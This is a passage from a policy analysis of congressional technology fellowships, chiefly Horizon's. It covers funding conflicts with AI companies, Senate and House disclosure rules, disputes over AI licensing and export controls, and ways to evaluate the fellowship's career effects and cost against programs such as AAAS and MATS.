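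The mistake means that the Act's safeguards, such as the written agreement and the check on the nonprofit, don't apply to fellows in Congress, but it doesn't make the placements illegal.

House members may not use private money or services to supplement their official budgets. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) makes an exception for fellowships that mainly benefit the fellow's education and do not give special interests an undue advantage. Apart from what the fellow learns, the fellow's assigned duties should not bring "any direct or indirect benefit" to the sponsor or to anyone else the fellow is affiliated with. In one of the manual's examples, a drug company pays a scientist to spend a year with the House Science Committee. The committee may accept this arrangement as long as the scientist does not work on legislation that will directly benefit the company.

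That example is easy to judge because the sponsor has a product. Horizon has no obvious gain from a bill on chip exports, but some of its donors may care a great deal about it. The manual does not specify whether the rule extends to a sponsor's donors, or whether seeing a favored policy become law counts as an indirect benefit. If a policy win counts, AAAS could hardly place a scientist who works on research funding, but if only money counts, an advocacy group could staff the offices it wants to persuade. The committee encourages members to ask for guidance about particular programs, and a careful host would do so.

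The House also has little power over the fellows themselves. According to the manual, paid fellows should follow the rules for House employees, but the House technically cannot enforce its rules against people it does not employ, so the member is responsible instead. In the 1990s, for example, the committee found that Speaker Newt Gingrich had misused volunteer help while assembling a leadership team.

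The Senate requires more paperwork. Under Rule 41 in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, a fellow who works full-time for more than 90 days must agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. The supervisor, usually the senator, must report who pays the fellow and how much. The report is due after the first four weeks, every quarter after that, and when the fellow leaves. These reports are public. The current form, the Senate Ethics Committee's *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025), also includes the fellow's start and end dates.

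Highly paid fellows must disclose their own finances too. The salary threshold was $132,552 in 2021, according to the Senate Ethics Committee's *Guide for Administrators* (2021). It has probably risen since, but a Horizon senior fellow in the Senate, paid $190,000 or more, would very likely have to file a disclosure.

The House had no equivalent of the supervisor's report when six groups, including the National Taxpayers Union, asked for one in *Congress* (2016), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). POGO policy analyst Tim Stretton made the same request to a House committee several years later. The 2022 manual still does not mention such a report, only that a sponsor should be willing to confirm its sponsorship in writing.

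Senate offices often fail to follow their own disclosure rule. *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*, testimony by Stretton that POGO published, describes the group's review of 2,014 Senate forms going back to 1988. About 16% of the supervisors' reports did not say who paid the fellow. In a second review, covering 2016 to 2018, the share was about 14%. Many offices filed nothing. When POGO checked the alumni list of one fellowship program, it found no paperwork for 76% of the fellows who had worked in the Senate.

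A complete form can still be misleading. One fellow listed AAAS as the source of pay when the money came from IEEE-USA, an engineers' group with its own policy agenda. Similarly, a form that names Horizon would not identify Good Ventures or any other donor.

### The funder's ties to AI companies

Politico's main concern was that fellows worked for the senators leading the effort to regulate AI while their original funder had close ties to two companies those senators might regulate. Politico documented these connections:

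- Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. A year earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had led a $50 million investment in Asana, the software company that Moskovitz then led. Asana and OpenAI also shared a board member, Adam D'Angelo.
- Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Open Philanthropy's Muehlhauser was one of Anthropic's four board members.
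- Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Horizon had a link of its own through Helen Toner, who sat on both its board and OpenAI's.

Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety research, not an investment, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. He called the idea that money motivated the funder or its grantees "misguided". Moskovitz pledged to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy.

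These replies answer the charge of personal greed fairly well but are less convincing about the conflict of interest. A director without shares still owes a duty to the company, and Muehlhauser oversaw a program that put people in offices that might regulate that company. Under Moskovitz's pledge, Anthropic's success would also mean more money for the causes he supports, possibly including Horizon. Outsiders can check the OpenAI grant and the board seats in public records, but they have to rely on the funder's own account of its motives.

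### Whether fellows should work on their funder's issues

By 2023 Stretton was running POGO's work on congressional oversight. He told Politico that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests, and that they should not draft bills or educate lawmakers on subjects where their backers stand to gain. He described the fellows as staff that the AI industry was "inserting" into Congress.

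That description was too strong, because a philanthropy, not the AI companies, paid the fellows. One fellow had come straight from OpenAI, but most had not worked for an AI company. Even without that description, Stretton's underlying rule would prohibit most of what a Horizon fellow does in Congress.

Zwetsloot answered that the program is "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that Horizon does not direct fellows to particular offices. He told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellows and hosts set their own agenda. Horizon's policy is to refuse money from any prospective donor who appears to want to influence specific policy outcomes through the fellowship.

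The word "specific" narrows that rule. Horizon would turn away a donor who wanted fellows to promote a particular licensing bill. It would probably accept one who wanted more people in government to take catastrophic AI risks seriously, which is close to what Open Philanthropy wanted in 2021. Horizon does not appear to publish a list of gifts it has refused, so outsiders can't tell how it applies the rule.

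Host offices can confirm who directs a fellow's work. Senator Heinrich's office and the House Science Committee said that their fellows worked under senior or policy staff. Senator Blumenthal's spokesperson said that the senator makes independent decisions, but would not say whether the fellow was working on AI licensing. Senator Rounds' office did not respond. Host supervision is probably the most important protection, because a senator's aides have no reason to let a fellow pursue someone else's agenda. But it works only if the aides know enough to notice a slanted briefing, and offices often take fellows because nobody there knows the subject.

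Horizon fellows also have less reason to please their sponsor than the rules imply. POGO's *Insidious and Totally Legal Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress* notes that fellows are generally expected to return to the organization that sent them. Horizon fellows have no job at Horizon to return to, unlike a scientist sent by a drug company. Some may still hope to work at a think tank that the same funder supports, which gives them a similar but weaker incentive.

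### Whether the public knows who pays

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico that there "should be full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". He thought paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask their connection to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or AI companies. He asked readers to imagine AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, using a seemingly independent foundation to put foreign policy experts in congressional offices.

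Public records do not support the idea that the program was disguised. Open Philanthropy advertised it under its own name, published the grant, and named the first fellows and their hosts. Politico found several of the later fellows on Horizon's website.

But Skaggs was right about the money. Horizon does not publish how much it receives from its first funder, and most of its 2024 contributions came through donor-advised funds. This is the easiest of the article's objections for Horizon to answer.

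### Present harms, distant risks and licenses

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that a focus on human extinction would distract lawmakers from problems AI already causes, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, agreed. He told Politico that people trying to advise Congress feel they get only "one shot" because it pays attention to technology so briefly.

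Jeffrey Hiday, a spokesperson for RAND, replied that analysts can study catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. Levine said that Open Philanthropy also funds people who don't share its concerns about catastrophe. Both statements are plausible, but neither addresses Venkatasubramanian's point about how much time lawmakers have. Nobody can observe what Congress would have discussed without the fellows. The fellows' assignments included the CHIPS Act, biotechnology and checking AI tools for unfairness, which is some evidence against a single agenda.

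Licensing was a more concrete dispute. Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, had proposed requiring companies to get a government license to work on advanced AI. Raji argued that only a few companies could meet the requirements, so licenses would entrench the dominant companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Levine countered that rules for the most advanced models would impose costs on companies that already have vast resources, while start-ups building less dangerous systems would not have to follow them.

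Each argument may be right about different companies. A start-up that makes a scheduling tool would not need a license, but one that wanted to compete with OpenAI would, and it would have fewer lawyers than OpenAI to help get it. The effect would depend on where Congress set the threshold and how much a license cost.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about licensing. OpenAI's Sam Altman had urged Congress to require licenses, while Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in June 2023 that licensing "looks like picking winners". Their disagreement makes it harder to argue that the funder's ties to both companies would push fellows toward a policy both wanted.

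Politico's best evidence of lobbying for licenses was an email from Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher who was not a Horizon fellow. In April 2023, he sent a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said the document was not yet final. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year and hosted Horizon fellows, so the email shows that people in the funder's network were promoting licenses, but not that fellows were.

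### Senator Banks and the export control bill

The same question came up in 2025 about a Republican, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana. He introduced the GAIN AI Act in August, according to the Washington Examiner. The bill would have required chipmakers to give American customers priority over foreign buyers for the most advanced chips. Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow, and many effective altruists support limits on selling such chips to China. The newspaper asked Banks's office whether the fellow had helped shape the bill and got no answer. Horizon replied that hosts entirely determine what fellows work on.

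The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the fellow was involved in the bill. During the fellow's time in Banks's office, that office and Senator Elizabeth Warren's wrote letters raising concerns about the chipmaker Nvidia's relationship with China. The article dates those letters before the drafting of the bill but leaves unclear whether the fellow was still in the office when drafting began. The supervisor's reports from Banks's office, if it filed them, would give the fellow's dates there. They would not show what the fellow worked on, but they could rule out involvement if the fellow left before then.

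Senator Banks also had his own reasons to want the bill. National security hawks favor export controls because advanced chips could help China's military. If the fellow did draft part of the bill, it may have been only because Banks asked.

Giving American buyers priority for advanced chips could help Anthropic, and so Moskovitz's investment, but it would help Anthropic's American competitors just as much. The benefit might also be small, since Altman argued that American companies were not short of these chips. Nvidia, which sells the chips, had the clearest financial reason to oppose the bill.

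The Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the annual defense bill, but Congress left it out of the final version in December 2025. Any influence the fellow may have had on the act therefore did not produce a law that year.

### Attacks on effective altruism in 2026

In 2023, effective altruism's opponents were mostly researchers and civil rights advocates who wanted stricter rules for existing AI systems. By 2026, the Trump administration was attacking the movement for promoting AI "doom", according to Forlini (2026) in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, while critics of these attacks called them a distraction from the public's growing concern about AI risks.

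Horizon itself does not appear to have faced a public inquiry in 2026, though a small or confidential inquiry could easily have gone unnoticed. The greater danger for the program may be political, because agency leaders can stop taking fellows without proving that anyone broke a rule. A fellow's link to an unpopular movement might be reason enough. But that same year, agencies needed AI security staff enough that Horizon started its Rapid Response Fellowship.

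### When technology companies help pay

Two months after its article about Horizon, Politico reported on congressional fellows funded partly by AI companies. AAAS had created a special group of six AI fellows for the offices of Heinrich, Rounds and three other senators, and for the Senate Banking Committee. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the money, according to the article.

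The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising both OpenAI and Microsoft's chief executive. He proposed the group to the head of AAAS at a dinner in July 2023, then asked friends at the companies for money. The fellows were in place by October. Mundie said he acted on his own initiative and that good policy requires talking to the people who build the technology.

| | Fellowship's first class, 2022 | AAAS AI fellows, 2023 |
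|---|---|---|
| Fellows in Congress | 2 of 15 | 6 of 6 |
| Source of money | Good Ventures, on Open Philanthropy's recommendation | Five technology companies (about 35%), plus foundations, nonprofits and individuals |
| Donors' financial interest in AI rules | Indirect, through Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic | Direct, through the companies' own products |
| Donors' role in choosing fellows | None, according to Open Philanthropy | None, according to AAAS |

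On money alone, the AAAS fellows had the more serious conflict. However, AAAS was more open about its funding. It named the companies and gave their combined share, and it kept their money out of its main fellowship program that year. The $150,000 that Horizon gave AAAS also went to these fellows, and Zwetsloot said it came from "leftover general funds".

Stretton compared the AAAS arrangement to large banks paying staff on the Banking Committee and called it a conflict of interest, as he had Horizon's. The Washington Examiner was less consistent in 2025, when it repeated his criticism of Horizon without mentioning the company-funded fellows at AAAS. Anyone who accepts the AAAS defense, that donors did not choose the fellows or their offices, should accept the same defense from Horizon if the facts support it. It would also be odd to object to Moskovitz's indirect stake in Anthropic but not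 to OpenAI's direct interest in its own regulation.

Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation was harsher about a Congressional Black Caucus Foundation program that had two technology fellows in House offices, one "presented by" Google and the other by Facebook. Graves thought this was probably legal but "almost certainly" unethical. Still, Graves saw well-run fellowships as a useful stopgap while Congress lacks the money for permanent experts.

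TechCongress avoids the problem by refusing corporate money, although LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman first financed it. It is also wary of applicants who want to work only on AI or only on cryptocurrency. Its founder, Travis Moore, argues that fellows protect Congress from industry. Experiences like his are the best argument for fellows paid by outside donors. As a congressional aide, Moore felt "deeply uncomfortable" when he had to ask a large technology company to explain a cybersecurity bill because nobody in Congress could.

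### Safeguards and their costs

POGO itself used several safeguards when it ran a small congressional fellowship in 2018 and 2019. It published each fellow's stipend, dates and supervising office, and fellows agreed not to work on anything that would benefit POGO. Finalists disclosed their affiliations, and some fellows had to sell assets or withdraw from particular work. Stretton told Congress that none of this placed an undue burden on POGO or the fellows. That is encouraging, but a watchdog group is unusually motivated to make such rules work, and POGO's program did not depend on experts in one industry.

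A public donor list is the simplest measure for Horizon. It should give each large donor's share of the budget and name the people behind donor-advised funds, because listing only "National Philanthropic Trust" would be of little use. Horizon would have to turn down some donors who insist on anonymity, but its reserves are large enough that it could afford to lose a few.

Publishing every placement, with dates, would fill the gap in the House's records and let outsiders check for patterns, and it would take very little staff time. Most of the burden would fall on fellows, who may be in their first policy job when a reporter or an angry activist finds their name. Agencies that do secret work might also refuse to have their fellows listed. Horizon could publish those placements later, or name only the department.

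Recusal, which means staying out of a matter because of a conflict, has greater drawbacks. Under Stretton's broad rule, an AI expert whose funder cares about AI policy could not work on AI policy, and the office would lose the expertise it wanted. A narrower rule would cover bills that mainly affect a fellow's former employer or a company in which the fellow owns shares or a major donor has invested. A fellow from OpenAI could then advise on military uses of AI but not on licenses for companies like OpenAI. Even this rule would exclude some fellows from the subjects they know best, and people with shares in a private company may not be able to sell them quickly.

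Hosts can supervise fellows more closely, which takes only time. A senior aide can check a fellow's briefing against other sources, and the office can get a second opinion before it adopts a proposal that the fellow's funder supports. The program can also stay out of fellows' work, as POGO did by discussing only pay, personnel problems and administration with them. If Horizon copied that rule, it would have to give up much of the mentoring it offers during placements, and probably some of the meetings with senior policy figures. New staff who know few people in Washington would miss that help.

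Pooled funding makes a program less dependent on any one donor, especially if the donors want different things. Nvidia wants to sell chips abroad and many effective altruists want to restrict those sales, so a program that took money from both would have little reason to favor either. But the organizers would spend more time raising money, and the public would have more interests to track. A limit on each donor's share would also make it harder to start a program. If Horizon had capped every donor at a quarter of its budget in 2022, it could not have opened with the money it had, because Good Ventures provided almost all of it.

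## Measuring whether the fellowship works

Horizon judges the fellowship mainly by how many people it has placed and how many stay in policy afterward. In its call for the 2027 cohort, reposted by Binghamton University, Horizon says over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time roles in policy and government. That is a high rate for people who could often earn much more elsewhere. But Horizon doesn't appear to have published an estimate of how many of them would be working in policy without the fellowship.

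### What Horizon counts

| Horizon's figure | Whom it covers | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100 fellows | Everyone in the fellowship since 2022 | How many left early |
| Over 150 career transitions by the end of 2025 | People in all of Horizon's programs | Whether internships and degree courses count |
| 100% retention | Alumni in policy, public service or graduate school | How many are students |
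| Over 90% retention | Alumni who took full-time roles in policy and government | How many work in government, and for how long |

The number of fellows is the easiest measure to check, but it depends on when they are counted. In early 2026, Horizon said in a job notice on MisuJob that the fellowship had helped more than 100 experts "fill vital roles". The first four classes had only about 85 fellows, so the higher figure probably included members of the 2026 class, who had not started work.

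The total for career transitions is harder to interpret. If it includes the 85 or so fellows from those four classes, about 65 transitions came from other programs. That fits a notice on Mediabistro in which Horizon credits its events, advising and headhunting with "many dozens" of transitions. But a transition could be a small step. The Career Accelerator, for example, helps people find internships, part-time work and graduate school places as well as full-time jobs, according to the La Follette School.

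The Horizon Institute for Public Service gave both retention rates in its call for the 2026 cohort, when it said it had "dozens of alumni". If it had 50, at most four people would account for the gap between 100% and over 90%. Counting graduate study as retention is defensible, since a junior fellow who leaves for a law degree may well return to policy. But that fellow may instead join a law firm, so the lower figure is better to quote.

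A rate for government alone would probably be much lower. If all 15 members of the first class had stayed in the kind of organization where they began, retention in policy would be 100%, but only five of them, or 33%, would work in government. *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a listing on the effective altruism movement's website, mistakenly gives the 90% as the share who move to "full-time government roles".

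Horizon also counts alumni who "have transitioned" to these roles, so the 90% could include a fellow who spent eight months on a committee's staff and then joined an AI company. The rate stayed above 90% from mid-2025 to mid-2026, even though federal hiring was frozen for much of 2025. That is encouraging, but a cumulative rate changes slowly, and alumni who couldn't get agency jobs may have gone to think tanks.

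Other fellowships report much lower retention. About half of each AAAS class stays in policy, a quarter return to their old field and a quarter go somewhere new, according to AAAS's *Alumni Career & Peer Support Resources*. The comparison somewhat favors Horizon because AAAS takes scientists who may want only a year away from research, while Horizon looks for people who want to change careers.

Canada's Health System Impact Fellowship, which places researchers in health organizations, offers a better model for reporting results. *Early Career Outcomes of Embedded Research Fellows* reports that, of the 87 alumni whose employment the program could trace, 37% worked in universities, 29% in the public sector, 17% in research on health care delivery, and the rest in companies, nonprofits and health care itself. Horizon could publish a similar breakdown without naming anyone.

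### Why retention is not the fellowship's effect

A fellowship could have perfect retention and no effect if everyone it chose would have found a policy job anyway. Horizon's applicants already want to work in policy, and Horizon picks the few who seem best suited to it, so its fellows would probably do better than most at getting a policy job on their own. At least seven of the 15 fellows in the first class had already worked in or around government.

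Retention and the counterfactual effect can move in opposite directions. If Horizon chose more people with policy experience, retention would probably rise while the program changed fewer careers. An engineer from a chip company is more likely than someone with policy experience to return to industry, but the fellowship probably deserves more of the credit if the engineer stays in government.

Hosts have alternatives too. A Senate office that doesn't get a Horizon fellow might take one from AAAS or TechCongress, or give the work to someone already on its staff. In the House, the usual alternative seems to be a staffer who handles AI along with other subjects. In *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026), Moran said his new fellow would come "on top of the legislative staffer".

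For Congress as a whole, Horizon's fellows probably don't displace many other fellows. Far more offices want an AAAS fellow than can get one, so an office that takes a Horizon fellow leaves an AAAS fellow free for another office. But an alum who gets one of the few permanent AI jobs on a committee may have displaced another qualified person.

### The best evidence comes from other programs

In *Getting Your Foot in the Door*, Linos, Sciepura and Wall (2025) compared fellows with finalists who had not received an offer or a placement. They studied 2,141 people from 17 cohorts of four US programs (Foster America, Govern For America, the Public Rights Project and the Presidential Management Fellows program). They used public professional profiles to follow people for up to nine years after they applied.

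They used a method called difference-in-differences. For each group, they measured how much government employment changed after the application, then subtracted the finalists' change from the fellows' change. This removes any steady difference between the groups, such as fellows always having been more likely to work in government. It assumes that without the program, government employment in both groups would have changed by the same amount.

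In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to have a government job. The gap then shrank but remained statistically significant for at least eight years from the start of the program. Finalists were more likely than fellows to work in education (by 12 points), professional services such as consulting (7 points) and other private companies (6 points). Unemployment and graduate school did not explain the gap.

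Linos and colleagues found that 57% of the finalists also worked in government at some point in the years after the fellowship period, so a program should not get credit for every fellow who stays in government. A program that reported only its fellows' careers would miss this.

Linos told Harvard Kennedy School that the problem seems to be access to government jobs more than motivation, because ordinary federal hiring is slow and confusing. Zwetsloot started the fellowship for a similar reason.

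The effect of Horizon's program could be larger or smaller than 30 points. It could be smaller because some agencies can hire fellows directly when programs like these end, while Horizon's fellows may have to compete for a permanent job. Horizon also counts think tank jobs, which rejected applicants can get without going through federal hiring. It could be larger because AI engineers whom Horizon rejects have unusually good offers from industry, so the fellowship may make more difference to engineers than to typical public policy graduates.

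The comparison is also flawed because selectors try to choose the people who will do best in government. If they are good at spotting people whose careers would soon advance anyway, some of the 30 points reflect selection rather than the fellowship.

Government service may be less likely to change the careers of senior people. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* (2026), a study of 27 people who had led AI work at federal agencies, concluded that the job mostly reinforced existing careers rather than redirecting them. People usually reach such posts after years in a profession, so they are most comparable to Horizon's senior fellows and the participants in its AI Rapid Response Fellowship. Someone who joins one of these programs from industry may well return to it. Lisa Einstein, who became a chief AI officer two years after starting the fellowship, was much earlier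 in her career.

### What an added policy career costs

The 2022 grant allows a rough calculation. Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for the first class, or about $191,000 for each of the 15 fellows.

We assume that 90% of the class, or 13.5 people on average, stay in policy. That is Horizon's rate for all its alumni, since Horizon doesn't appear to publish one for 2022 alone. We then subtract the people who would have worked in policy anyway. Nobody knows that share, so the table shows four possibilities.

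| Assumed share of the class who would have worked in policy anyway | Policy careers added | Cost of each added career |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | $319,000 |
| 47%, the seven fellows with known policy experience | 6.5 | $442,000 |
| 60% | 4.5 | $638,000 |
| 80% | 1.5 | $1.9 million |

The 60% row is probably the most useful starting point. It implies a gap of 30 points between what happened and what would have happened without the fellowship, the same gap Linos and colleagues found in the first year. Their estimate is for government jobs and for other programs, so the match does not confirm the $638,000 figure. But the 30% row assumes that this fellowship is twice as effective as those programs.

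The cost per year of service also depends on how long people stay. At $638,000 per career, the cost is about $32,000 per year if the career lasts 20 years and $319,000 per year if it lasts two. Horizon's current figures are not enough to distinguish between these cases.

The calculation leaves out several costs. Second terms may have required more money, and the program may have become more expensive. Dividing Horizon's 2024 spending by roughly 25 new fellows a year gives about $210,000 per fellow, although that money also paid for its website, workshops and career advice.

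It also leaves out benefits. A committee gets a year of work from a fellow even if that fellow later returns to industry or would have entered policy anyway. Some of that work may matter a great deal. One person who writes a good rule on DNA synthesis could accomplish more than several people who stay in government for decades and achieve little.

Finally, the calculation counts every added career as a benefit. A supporter who thinks Congress badly needs people who understand AI might find $638,000 cheap. A critic who thinks fellows draw attention away from the harms AI already causes would consider some of those careers harmful. Better data on jobs won't settle this disagreement, because the two sides disagree about which policies are good.

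### What funders and evaluators have published

No one appears to have published an evaluation comparing fellows with similar people who did not take part. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, has recommended Horizon to donors. Its recommendation is a useful outside opinion on whether to donate to Horizon, but it is not a substitute for that comparison.

Open Philanthropy has studied how people enter the careers it wants to support, but not through this program. In 2020, before the fellowship existed, Eli Rose and a colleague at Open Philanthropy surveyed people who did longtermist work or were interested in it. The survey had about a tenth as many respondents as that year's general survey of effective altruists, but it collected much more information from each, including their life story and which organizations had influenced them.

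Rose and his colleague invited people whom they or their advisers considered promising, and they expected to have missed many others. The responses can show what influenced people who reached longtermist work, but not how often the same influences failed to lead others there. They also asked in several ways what had been important in people's careers, which produced several measures. An evaluator who asks fellows whether Horizon changed their careers should expect the same problem, especially since grateful alumni may give the program too much credit.

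Later, the Open Philanthropy team that funds efforts to bring people into longtermist work wrote that it had become more confident in its past grants and was spending less time evaluating opportunities. Its reason was that grantees seemed to be bringing in promising people "at a good rate". Like retention, that rate doesn't show how many of those people would have come anyway. The team was assessing only its own grants, not the fellowship.

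The AAAS fellowship is over 50 years old and has been evaluated more, though much of that evaluation relies on the opinions of people involved. AAAS reports that 76% of its alumni continued to advocate for a specific policy, 88% gained lasting professional contacts and 84% translate science to help solve complex problems. These figures suggest that alumni value the program, but they can't show what it changed without answers from similar scientists who were not fellows.

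All Native Managed Services' *2018-2022 Final Monitoring, Evaluation, and Performance Report* is a more detailed evaluation, covering 133 AAAS fellows who worked at the US Agency for International Development between 2018 and 2022. Program managers held a meeting of about an hour each year for each fellow. They spoke to the fellow's mentor alone for 10 to 15 minutes, then to both together, then to the fellow alone. Mentors rated how well the fellow fitted into the office, whether the fellow's scientific and policy advice was evident in the office's work, and how satisfied they were. They also said whether the office was likely to want a fellow the next year.

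The feedback was "quite positive". All Native Managed Services employed the fellows under a contract with the agency, so it had an interest in good results. It also did not report what similar offices did without fellows. But the separate conversations are worth copying, because a supervisor might not criticize a fellow who is in the room. The agency also paid for these fellows, so its wish for more is better evidence than a request from a host that gets them for free.

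Programs like these often do little evaluation. In the Rita Allen Foundation's *SciEng Fellowships Report* (2020), a review of science communication fellowships, many program staff regretted how little evaluation they did and said they lacked money and staff. Horizon has less of an excuse, since its reserves would cover almost four years of spending.

### A better test

Horizon already has most of what it needs for a comparison like the one Linos and colleagues made. It scores its applicants and has more good ones than it can place, so some probably miss out narrowly each year. Horizon could ask all finalists for permission to look up their jobs later, then compare the finalists just above the cutoff with those just below it.

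The groups would have to come from the same years. *Outcomes of the NCI cancer prevention fellowship program* compared 189 alumni of a National Cancer Institute fellowship with 52 well-qualified applicants who had not taken part. The alumni had finished their postdoctoral work between 1987 and 2024, while 92.3% of the applicants had finished theirs since 2010, so many alumni had had much longer to reach senior jobs.

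One class would give only a rough answer. Suppose 90% of 35 fellows and 60% of 35 near misses were in policy jobs. The difference would be 30 points, with a margin of error of about 19 points. Three classes of that size would reduce the margin to about 11 points, which is enough to tell a large effect from a negligible one, but not a 25-point effect from a 35-point one.

A lottery would give more convincing evidence. If Horizon had 20 equally good candidates for its last ten places, it could draw names, and any later difference between those chosen and those turned down would be due to the fellowship or to chance. Some applicants would dislike this, and Horizon could no longer use small differences in judgment to make its last choices, but it has to turn down ten of the 20 either way.

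Some applicants who narrowly miss the fellowship may join the Career Accelerator or get a job through Horizon's headhunting. Comparing them with fellows would then measure what the fellowship adds to Horizon's other help, and would understate Horizon's overall effect. Recording which services each person used would make the results easier to interpret.

Hosts need a separate test. Before matching begins, Horizon could ask each office whether, without a fellow, it would hire someone, take a fellow from another program, give the work to existing staff or leave it undone. The answers would be more reliable before a host has met a fellow it likes. Most Horizon fellows receive more than one offer, so some offices lose the person they wanted. Horizon could call those offices a year later to ask whether they found someone else, and compare what happened with their original answers.

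The last part is to follow everyone for at least five years. The first class will reach five years after the fellowship in 2028 or 2029, depending on whether a fellow stayed for a second term. The results should count people in government, think tanks, companies, universities and graduate school separately, and include the number of people Horizon could not trace. Horizon could also report how many alumni work at organizations that its large donors support.

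Outsiders could do some of this now, since Open Philanthropy named the first class and many professional profiles are public. But only Horizon knows who nearly got in, so an independent researcher would need its cooperation.

### Signs that a program is failing

A program can go wrong long before a five-year study is finished. A funder, a host or Horizon's own board could watch for these signs:

- Hosts take one fellow and don't ask for another, or lose interest when asked to pay part of the salary.
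- Each class includes more people who already have policy jobs. Retention may look excellent while the program changes fewer careers.
- Alumni stay in policy mainly at think tanks that the fellowship's own donors support. They count toward retention, but government gains few permanent staff.
- Fellows take a government job and leave within a year or two, especially for companies their office oversaw.
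- Offices from one party stop hosting fellows, even though the program still offers them.
- Supervisors praise fellows but cannot name a memo, a hearing or a decision that a fellow improved.
- The program switches to a broader definition of success, or stops publishing a figure it used to publish.

Some of these signs can have innocent causes. A hiring freeze can push alumni into think tanks for a year, and an office may stop hosting because its member retired. A sign is more worrying if it appears in two or three classes in a row, or if hosts and alumni give the same explanation for it unprompted.

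## How building policy talent differs from building technical researchers

In 2021, the year it announced the Technology Policy Fellowship, Open Philanthropy also ran the Open Phil AI Fellowship, which funded doctoral students in machine learning, the branch of AI in which computers learn from data. Both programs were looking for people interested in AI's long-term effects. But students in the AI Fellowship could choose their own research, while policy fellows went to work for other organizations.

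### What each program cost

Open Philanthropy chose five students from more than 397 applicants for the 2021 class and recommended about $1.3 million for them over five years, according to Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship*. Open Philanthropy's version, on its own website, gives about $1.0 million for four students but still names five. Most likely one student gave up the award or found other funding, and Open Philanthropy corrected the total but not the list. The discrepancy barely matters here, because the cost over five full years is $52,000 per student per year in the first version and $50,000 in the second.

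Both yearly figures are probably too low. UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020) lists annual support for that round of a $40,000 stipend, $10,000 for research, and tuition and fees through the fifth year of the doctorate. The stipend and research money alone total $50,000 a year. Four of the five students had already begun their doctorates, so some must have received less than five years of support. If the average was four years, the $1.3 million comes to $65,000 per student per year.

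| | AI Fellowship, 2021 class | Technology Policy Fellowship, first class |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 5 | 15 |
| Total | About $1.3 million | $2,869,940 |
| Total per fellow | $260,000 | $191,000 |
| Length of support | Up to 5 years | 6 months to 2 years |
| Cost per fellow per year | $52,000 to $65,000 | $110,000 to $221,000 |

The higher policy figure applies if every fellow left after the first term, and the lower one applies if everyone stayed as long as the rules allowed. The lower figure is hard to believe, because in the next round Open Philanthropy offered regular fellows up to $123,000 a year in pay and allowances, not counting program costs.

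A year of a policy fellow's time therefore cost roughly two to four times as much as a year of a doctoral student's. Some of that gap exists because the policy grant also covered the cost of running the program, while the AI Fellowship figure covers only support for the students, whose universities already gave them supervisors and somewhere to work. The rest is mostly pay. Doctoral students accept a small stipend because they are earning a degree, but a professional who moves to Washington for a year expects a salary.

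### MATS, a shorter research program

Research training can be expensive. MATS, a nonprofit, pairs trainees with experienced AI safety researchers for 10 to 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley, California, with a smaller group in London. *Summer 2026* describes MATS's largest round so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The pay and computing budget in this table come from *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, and the share of alumni in the field comes from MATS.

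| | MATS, summer 2026 | Horizon Fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 120 | 35 in the 2026 class |
| Length | 10 to 12 weeks, with a possible extension of 6 to 12 months | 6 or 12 months, with a possible second term |
| Pay | $15,000 for the summer, plus housing and meals | $78,000 to $190,000 or more a year for the 2027 class |
| Computing budget | $12,000 | None listed |
| Alumni still in the field | 75% of those who finished before 2026 | Over 90% |

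MATS extends the fellowship for about 80% of the fellows who apply to stay on. During the extension they receive $7,680 a month, plus $8,000 a month for computing, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship Apply by June 7th*. A full year at those rates would cost $188,160, compared with $150,000 for a regular Horizon fellow, and more than half of the MATS money would go to computing.

The MATS and Horizon alumni rates measure different things. MATS counts people who work in AI alignment, transparency and security, which can include jobs at AI companies. Horizon would presumably count a fellow who took such a job as having left policy. Neither rate measures how many people would have entered the field without the program.

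### Testing for talent

The AI Fellowship chose students for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and interest in AI's long-term effects. A researcher can succeed by being extremely good at one thing. One MATS mentor, who works on the theory of when people can trust AI systems, tells applicants that their fit is roughly their philosophical skill multiplied by their mathematical skill. A congressional fellow with those skills would also have to work well with other staff, such as the press secretary.

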